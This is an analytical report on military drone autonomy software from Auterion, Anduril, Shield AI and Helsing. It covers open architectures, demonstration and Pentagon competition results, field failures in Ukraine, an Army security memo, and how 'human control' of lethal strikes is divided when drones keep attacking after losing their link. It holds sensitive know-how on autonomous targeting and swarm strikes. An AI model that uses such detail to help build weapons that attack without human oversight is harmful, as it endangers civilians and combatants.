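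Both programs used the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a set of interfaces that the Air Force requires partly to avoid vendor lock-in. A third supplier, Collins Aerospace, used the same interfaces on a competing jet from General Atomics. The Air Force concludes in *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* that mission software "can be decoupled from specific vehicle hardware". Terhorst recommends a similar arrangement, in which companies own the software and the government sets the standard.

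The switch was quick in the air, but engineers from both companies had spent months preparing for it and had run many simulations. Jason Levin, an Anduril engineering executive, called the integration a "significant technical endeavor". Hivemind also ran on top of the jet's existing flight control software, so the Air Force could replace the supplier of the mission software and still depend on Anduril for the aircraft. Weapons integration and flights with several aircraft were still to come.

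### What the demonstrations can and can't show

Auterion's main evidence for mixing manufacturers is its December 2025 demonstration for government customers in Munich. Chomsky, relying on Auterion's announcement, reports in *Auterion conducts first multi-manufacturer hybrid drone swarm strike demonstration* that eight first-person-view drones and two fixed-wing drones, from three manufacturers, searched for targets and made a coordinated attack as one swarm. All ten ran Auterion's software, so the event showed that one company's product works on several airframes. It didn't attempt to make swarms from different software suppliers cooperate, which an alliance would need if its members bought from different suppliers.

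In the next test, on 13 January 2026 at Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator directed three drones with live warheads, which destroyed three separate targets, according to Auterion (2026). Members of four US armed services watched. Janes also cites the company as its source for the result, in Rozouvan (2026), *Auterion Airlogix JV's UAVs for Ukraine to include swarming capability*.

Three hits from three drones are encouraging but weak evidence of reliability, since drones that hit only half the time would still produce that result once in eight attempts. Auterion also chose the time and the targets, and no enemy was trying to stop the drones. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* reports Meier's claim that Nemyx can scale to "hundreds" of aircraft, but its largest reported swarm had 20. The number of pairs that could collide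 grows much faster than the swarm, from 45 with ten drones to almost 45,000 with 300.

Integrated companies can stage similar events. In August 2026 Anduril launched a group of its Altius-700 drones from a Black Hawk helicopter, and the drones found targets and shared data with one another, according to Militarnyi's *In the U.S., a Black Hawk Helicopter Deployed a Swarm* (2026).

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition offers a more independent measure, because officials kept the score. Auterion came fifth with 77 points in the first round, held at Fort Benning in Georgia from 18 February to early March 2026. NextGen Defense lists Neros second with 87.5, about 12 points behind the winner, Skycutter. Organisers left jamming and the loss of satellite navigation to the second round, according to DroneXL (2026), so the first round provides little evidence of performance in the conditions where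 Auterion's guidance should help most. Officials also scored complete drones, so the software's contribution cannot be separated from the airframe's.

The second round led to plans to buy about 60,000 drones (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). Neros and Perennial Autonomy scored highest (Terrill, 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition*).

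Shield AI's best argument for licensing is speed. In October 2026 it said that Hivemind had helped Honeywell Aerospace achieve autonomous flight in six weeks instead of an estimated 54. The figures come from a joint statement by the two companies (Terrill, 2026, *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks*). Honeywell's engineers began in late April and had a multirotor drone flying with their software by mid-June. In a demonstration on 8 July it took off, followed a route, went around a no-fly zone and returned. A harder task took until October, when a scout drone identified and tracked a target and passed the information to a second aircraft, which flew there and delivered a payload.

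Honeywell developed something quickly, but the 54-week figure is an estimate for work that was never carried out. The comparison is also between licensing ready-made software and building it from scratch, so it doesn't apply to a military that buys a finished HX-2.

### Anduril's failed tests and the Army's security memo

The Wall Street Journal's *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (2025) reported several setbacks at Anduril. During one US Navy exercise, drone boats that relied on Lattice had to be towed back to shore, which took sailors through the night. In a follow-up report, quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, four sailors accused Anduril of misguiding the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if no one corrected the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Sherwood News reported that in another test,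 an Anduril counter-drone system crashed and started a 22-acre fire at a California airport.

Two Anduril drones also failed, possibly because of hardware, though the causes aren't public. An Altius fell 2.4 km during a test at Eglin Air Force Base, and a Ghost X helicopter drone crashed during US Army training in Germany, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*.

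Anduril doesn't deny that it fails often, and says it tests constantly, fixes what breaks and tests again. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the Altius incidents were "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests. Reed Albergotti of Semafor thinks a company whose worst problem is failed tests is doing very well. That seems fair for early prototypes, but it's less reassuring for the Navy exercise, where the sailors thought someone could have died. Without a count of failures and tests, outsiders can't tell whether Anduril's record is unusual.

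On 5 September 2025, Army official Gabriele Chiulli wrote a memo criticising the security of a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control and rating it "very high risk", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), which carries Reuters reporting. Anduril was building the system with Palantir, Microsoft and smaller firms to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Any authorised user could open all applications and data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not checked. One had 25 serious code vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that needed assessment.

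Anduril called this an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that no one had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Chiulli's supervisor said the memo had helped the Army sort and reduce the risks. Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) reports that Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said the company had since switched on existing Lattice features. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that, according to an Army official, by August 2026 the Army was scanning and reviewing every application before letting it into the system.

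Part of this comes from openness, because each outside application gives an attacker another possible way in and someone has to inspect it. The missing access controls are a separate problem, since a single-company system would need them too.

The Army had tested versions from Anduril and Lockheed Martin in parallel, the kind of competition Terhorst favours. In June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead the common data layer and Lockheed to help implement it. According to DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026), soldiers in a July exercise in the Mojave liked the live location tracking but reported fairly frequent connection faults and overheating hardware. One remedy for the overheating was to lay T-shirts soaked in iced water over the antennas.

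### Results in Ukraine

Helsing's HX-2 drone has the most detailed combat record, and much of it is poor. Kyiv Post reports that only 25% of the drones launched in front-line tests by one Ukrainian regiment, citing a November 2025 German defence ministry presentation obtained by Bloomberg. Bloomberg's sources blamed mechanical problems, including with the catapult. The drones also lacked some planned AI functions, according to Espreso, so the tests didn't cover all of Helsing's software. Helsing said it didn't know of the presentation, rejected the criticism and called the share of successful first flights "encouraging", according to UNITED24 Media.

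Politico then obtained ministry data on 14 missions, in which the HX-2 reached its target five times, according to the article reproduced in ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026). According to the data, most losses were due to technical problems, such as unstable video and limited target acquisition, rather than Russian countermeasures. Helsing replied that the sample was too small for any conclusion and that the drone's hit rate was at or near 100% in trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya. Kohanets and Frolova report in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* that Germany's top general, Carsten Breuer, had also cited a rate above 90% in tests.

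Fourteen missions is a small sample, but if each drone had an 80% chance of hitting, a result this bad would happen less than once in 2,000 tries. That assumes the missions were independent, though one faulty batch could have caused several of the failures. The most likely explanation is that the early HX-2 worked much worse at the front than on test ranges.

The HX-2 may have improved since. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* describes a film by a state-owned Ukrainian outlet in which soldiers say about 80% of launched drones hit their targets. But when a DW reporter was with a crew, the motor failed at the first launch attempt, and the crew later had to abort the flight because of navigation trouble under cloud. On the next deployment, in better weather and without the reporter, the crew hit a truck and recorded it. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown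 at the front for a fundamental assessment.

Anduril's Altius did worse, and Ukraine stopped using it because Russian jamming affected it so badly, according to the Journal's report. Shield AI's V-BAT passed Ukrainian jamming tests after eight months of changes in 2024. Fortune (2025) reports that it flew more than 35 missions in 2025 and identified over 200 Russian targets. Those are surveillance results and don't show how many of the targets were destroyed.

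Auterion has delivered far more equipment than the others, but no independent hit rate for that equipment appears to be public. The available figures come from the company and date from the launch of the Skynode S in 2024. The Defense Post (2024) reported Auterion's claim that drones could hit their targets up to 90% of the time under jamming. The Decoder reported Meier's claim of a 100% hit rate in the first deployments, compared with 20% to 40% for manually controlled drones. Neither article gives the number of missions.

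Even on those figures, a Shrike costs more per hit than the cheapest manual drones. At about $2,000 each and a 90% hit rate, Shrikes cost roughly $2,200 per hit. The manual drones cost $400 each and hit 20% to 40% of the time, which works out to between $1,000 and $2,000 per hit. Neither estimate includes the warhead or the pilot time wasted on missed attacks. Terminal guidance is therefore most valuable where pilots are scarce or jamming would defeat a manual drone.

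| Product | Sent to Ukraine | Missions reported | Result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auterion strike kits | More than 30,000 by January 2026; deliveries of 50,000 Shrikes with kits began in July 2026 | No figure | Up to 90% or 100% hits, from Auterion in 2024 |
| Helsing HX-2 | 6,000 announced; few flown by early 2026 | 14 | 5 hits; soldiers elsewhere say about 80% |
| Helsing HF-1 | About 2,000 | No figure | Over 50% hits near Pokrovsk, from a sergeant |
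| Anduril Altius | About 100 | No figure | Withdrawn |
| Shield AI V-BAT | No figure | More than 35 in 2025 | Over 200 targets identified |

The HX-2 looks worse than Auterion's kits partly because journalists obtained its records. Germany has paid for HX-2s in Ukraine and very probably for the Shrikes as well, so its defence ministry could ask Ukrainian units how many of each drone they launched, how many hit their targets and why each of the others missed.

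## What does each company say about human control of a strike?

All four companies say people control the use of force, and they all sell software that keeps working when its operator can't reach it. Both can be true because "human control" can refer to several decisions made at different times.

### In the loop, on the loop and four decisions

"Human in the loop" means a person must approve each attack. "Human on the loop" means the system can attack without approval, but a person supervises and can stop it. Politicians and companies use both phrases loosely. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) treats "the loop" as a general term for a decision-making process, so the term doesn't specify which decisions are included.

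"Meaningful human control" has the same weakness. The University of Bonn's *Scenarios of Interaction* warns that the phrase calms public debate but often leaves unclear what makes control meaningful. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* credits the British campaign group Article 36 with making the phrase central to the debate. The group wanted international law to require such control over each attack.

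Human control of a strike depends on who makes four separate decisions: choosing the target, approving the attack, stopping it after launch, and setting the rules under which the software may act. These rules cover where a drone may fly, what it may attack, and what it does if its communications link fails.

Suppose a soldier sees an armoured vehicle in a drone's video, marks it and orders an attack. The drone locks on, jamming cuts the link, and the drone flies on and hits the vehicle. The soldier chose the target and approved the attack, but no one could stop it after the link failed, even if an ambulance had pulled up beside the vehicle. Other people had probably set the rule that the drone continues without a link. Engineers wrote it into the software, and a commander accepted it when issuing the drone.

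The software's task was to keep recognising the marked vehicle from one video frame to the next. If it had confused two similar trucks, it would in effect have changed the target without human approval.

Decisions were divided differently in a recent Swedish test. The drone picked its own target and bombed it, using a map that a person had drawn, according to *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026). The person had thus helped set the limits on what the software could choose to hit.

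### Auterion: from one missile to a launcher full of drones

When Auterion launched the Skynode S in June 2024, Lorenz Meier compared it to the Javelin, an American anti-tank missile that guides itself to a target its operator has chosen. "I would have serious concerns about anything more autonomous," he said, according to The Decoder. But Auterion (2024) advertised "fully autonomous flight to reach and destroy ground targets" in its press release. The two statements are compatible if "autonomous" in the press release describes the flight and not the choice of target.

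The same question came up with Nemyx in September 2025, when Auterion described a video of a swarm "autonomously engaging two separate tank targets" and Meier said the technology "identifies, prioritizes, and neutralizes multiple threats". The launcher Auterion introduced in October 2026 seems more restrictive. According to CPM Defence Network's *Auterion Nemyx* (2026), a person assigns every target before the software launches one drone or a swarm.

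These descriptions are probably consistent. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* that in Hawaii in November 2025, an operator marked four vehicles with a Nemyx function called Pixel Lock, and the drones then attacked on their own. Auterion says that at Camp Blanding two months later, the operator assigned objectives and authorised lethal effects. In both cases the drones acted autonomously only after a person had chosen the targets. The September announcement doesn't state who chose the two tanks, so the procedure may or may not have been the same.

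"Prioritizes" is the harder word to reconcile with the launcher. Software that ranks targets affects which ones a hurried operator looks at first, even though it doesn't approve an attack.

Meier used to emphasize limits and now emphasizes speed. In January 2026 he said the aim was "collapsing the kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it, so that the enemy had no time to react. His stated rule is still that people decide, but they now do so in different circumstances. In July he told Biggs that a soldier would point Auterion's first interceptor at an identified threat, and that launchers would follow. The October launcher can wait in the field for months on external power, and any vehicle with Auterion's technology can send it a target. The person who assigns that target may be far away and see it only on a screen.

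Auterion's *Code of ethics* contains no rule on who must approve a strike. The company promises to work only with democratically elected governments in countries with a free press, and to avoid technologies whose purposes conflict with widely accepted principles of international law. It also promises not to withhold its technology from democratic institutions. That promise could conflict with Meier's concerns if an elected government asked for drones that pick their own targets.

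### Anduril: Luckey and his colleagues

Anduril's leaders have stressed different things. Trae Stephens, a co-founder, said in 2023 that an accountable person should be in the loop for every decision that could involve lethal force. In autumn 2024 Palmer Luckey attacked the idea that refusing autonomy is the moral choice, asking what was moral about a landmine that can't tell a school bus from a Russian tank. Anduril's spokesperson clarified that Luckey didn't mean robots should kill people on their own. TechCrunch reported all three statements in *Silicon Valley is debating if AI weapons should be allowed to decide to kill* (2024).

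Luckey said "I love killer robots" in a TED interview in April 2025, according to Defence Connect's *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey*. He added that for thousands of years people have built weapons that act without them, such as pit traps. In December 2025, he said there was no moral high ground in using inferior technology, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anduril CEO Palmer Luckey*.

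The comparison with traps shows that autonomy in weapons is old, but that doesn't make it acceptable. Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, largely because a mine can't tell a soldier from a child. Luckey's better point is that a weapon with good sensors could tell them apart, but he assumes that it would recognise targets well enough in real conditions.

Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, sounds more cautious than Luckey. Asked in July 2024 when robots alone would fight wars, he answered "never", according to Axios' *Anduril CEO* (2024). His reason was that wars are about forcing people to give in, so they always have a human dimension. That reason concerns the purpose of war, and it would still hold if software approved every shot. In January 2025 he talked about AI sorting through large amounts of information so that people could make better decisions (George and Schimpf,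 *How AI Is Changing Warfare with Brian Schimpf, CEO of Anduril*, 2025). He and Luckey don't contradict each other, but a customer who heard only Schimpf would get a different idea of the company from one who heard only Luckey.

Since 2026 Luckey has focused on who should set the limits. The Pentagon had fallen out with the AI company Anthropic, which wanted contract terms to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Luckey argued that companies shouldn't have the power to steer American foreign policy and that such choices belong "in the hands of the people" (Angelo, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, 2026). He thought someone more tactful might have won similar terms (Axios, *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic*, 2026). On Luckey's view, Anduril's opinion about human approval matters less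 than the government's.

Anduril's products fit both kinds of control. When the company announced the armed Bolt in 2024, it said the operator decides where to look, what to follow, how to engage and when to strike, which puts a person in the loop until launch or loss of the link. According to Built In's *Anduril’s AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever*, Lattice sometimes "acts autonomously under human supervision", which puts a person on the loop.

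According to Church (2025) in *Drone Manufacturer Anduril's Richard Drake*, the Roadrunner interceptor can take off, detect an airborne threat and destroy it, or fly home if the object turns out to be harmless. Church doesn't say who approves the interception. Stephens's rule could still hold if uncrewed drones were the only targets Roadrunner attacked without approval, since no one would be on board to die. Drake, who runs Anduril's British business, told Church only that the company must "follow the law of war".

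### Shield AI: a promise about Washington

Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's co-founder and a former Navy SEAL, told TechCrunch in September 2024 that American weapons would never be fully autonomous, in the sense of an algorithm making the final decision to kill. "Congress doesn't want that," he said. "No one wants that." Luckey made his landmine remark five days later, which suggests that not everyone in the industry agreed.

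Tseng was partly predicting what American politicians would allow. A prediction is weaker than a company rule because it offers no protection if the politicians change their minds.

Tseng's statement fits the V-BAT on a surveillance flight, since the aircraft only reports what it finds. It will be harder to apply to armed jets. Shield AI sells Hivemind on its ability to continue a mission without communications, and a jet that has lost contact can't receive approval for a strike. To be consistent with his position, it would have to hold fire or attack only targets that a person had approved earlier. Shield AI's general promise that the mission continues doesn't specify which the jet would do.

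A company that licenses Hivemind Enterprise to build its own behaviours also helps decide what the aircraft does after losing its link. Shield AI can restrict those behaviours through licence terms or the design of its tools, but a statement by Tseng doesn't bind a licensee. Auterion has much the same problem with targeting apps from outside developers.

### Helsing: who may buy, and what the drone may do

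Helsing's public position on ethics focuses more on choosing customers than the other companies' positions do. It sells only to democracies, according to Contrary Research, which belongs to an investment firm. At first Helsing relied on the Democracy Index, a country ranking by the Economist's research arm, but the index didn't settle borderline cases or account for the standards a country holds itself to in war. It classes Ukraine, one of Helsing's main customers, as a "hybrid regime" and not a democracy. Helsing now holds company-wide ethics workshops where employees discuss which countries to supply, but the founders make the final decision.

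The workshops let employees object before a sale but not veto it, and outsiders can't check how the founders weigh what employees say. A sales policy also has no effect on how an approved customer uses the weapon.

Torsten Reil similarly explains the company's purpose by arguing that people who want to live in open societies must be able to protect them. He was dismayed when Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract in 2018. Gundbert Scherf comes closer to addressing control when he says Altra gives operators "more time to make decisions" and lets them be more precise and lethal. Both men give reasons to build the software but don't specify when it may attack.

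Helsing has said since December 2024 that, for the HX-2, a human stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. This wording leaves open whether the drone needs human approval to attack (in the loop) or only a human supervisor (on the loop). The Next Web's *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation* (2026) is just as imprecise in describing systems that leave people in charge of "the decisions that matter".

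Contrary Research also reports that an HX-2 can search for, re-identify and engage targets after losing its link, while Helsing stipulates "full human control and oversight". If the operator confirmed the target before the link failed, the situation is the same as in the soldier example. If the link fails earlier, any attack would depend on what the operator supplied before launch, and no one could supervise it. Helsing could call that full human control only by counting the launch order as approval. It doesn't appear to have said publicly whether the drone attacks or aborts in that situation.

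### What governments require

The US Department of Defense doesn't require a human in the loop. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, says weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive also requires realistic testing and controls that trained operators can readily understand. A weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or seek further instructions.

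The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input. Senior officials must normally approve such weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy defence secretary can waive this in urgent cases. Some supervised defensive weapons are exempt, including certain systems that protect bases from sudden or massed attacks.

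A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. That category includes "fire and forget" missiles, so the drone in the soldier example would normally not need the extra review. An HX-2 that attacked without confirmation would be harder to classify, because planners would have to show that it was very likely to find only the target the operator had in mind.

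Germany does not appear to have published an equivalent of the directive. Its 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons completely beyond human control, but the government that signed it left office in 2025. At the United Nations, Germany and France have proposed banning such weapons and regulating other lethal autonomous weapons. None of the weapons in this comparison clearly falls under such a ban, because a person at least launches them or sets their limits.

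German writers have discussed what more detailed rules would need to settle. According to a chapter published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, it could be unclear who is responsible when an autonomous weapon causes unjustifiable harm to civilians. Grübel and Müller, in *Verantwortungsvoller Umgang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz*, argue that the armed forces can't shut themselves off from AI but must reconcile it with the constitution's protection of human dignity. A procurement official couldn't use these principles to decide whether an HX-2 may attack without confirmation.

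Britain's public position is stricter. Church reports that a human must always be in the loop when British forces use hardware such as Anduril's for targeting and firing, though Al Carns, then veterans minister, had suggested this might change.

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. They have two years and haven't decided whether the rules will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The companies don't have to change anything yet. Auterion's launcher, as described, would meet a rule that a person must select every target. A rule that a person must always be able to stop an attack would affect every drone in this report that continues after losing its link.

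### When one person approves many attacks

Critics object that approval can become a formality. The operator of a single drone can study the target, but someone supervising a swarm may only have time to accept what the software proposes. If 20 drones each present a target within two minutes, the operator has an average of six seconds per target. With 200 drones, the average falls to 0.6 seconds.

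Keeping a human in the loop does not always prevent a mistaken strike, even when no swarm is involved. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in the Iraq war shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon review found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide.

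The companies' best reply is that automation can free the operator to think. A pilot steering a drone by video has little attention left for anything else. "Software has to do the heavy lifting, while humans make the decisions," Meier said in a December 2025 announcement (Auterion, 2025). Scherf makes a similar point about giving operators more time. The argument is convincing when the number of targets stays small, as with the three at Camp Blanding. But armies buy swarms partly so that one person can attack more targets, and the operator then spends the time saved on flying approving more strikes.

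Luckey's answer is to make the software dependable. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026), he said that AI for fighter jets, unlike a chatbot, can respond in exactly the same way every time. He said he would bet his life on it telling a Chinese destroyer from a fishing boat. However, a destroyer at sea is about the easiest target to recognize, and consistent software can still misidentify a half-hidden truck every time. Luckey also told his audience not to trust him, since he makes money from weapons, and to ask the military units that work out how to use those weapons.

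Those units could slow the swarm's attack so that the operator can check each target. They could also let the operator approve a whole group at once, such as every vehicle in a column. The Pentagon's directive already allows this, since an operator may select "specific target groups". Group approval works well enough for a column of tanks in open country. If an ambulance has joined the column, the operator has to notice it before approving the group, or the software has to leave it out.
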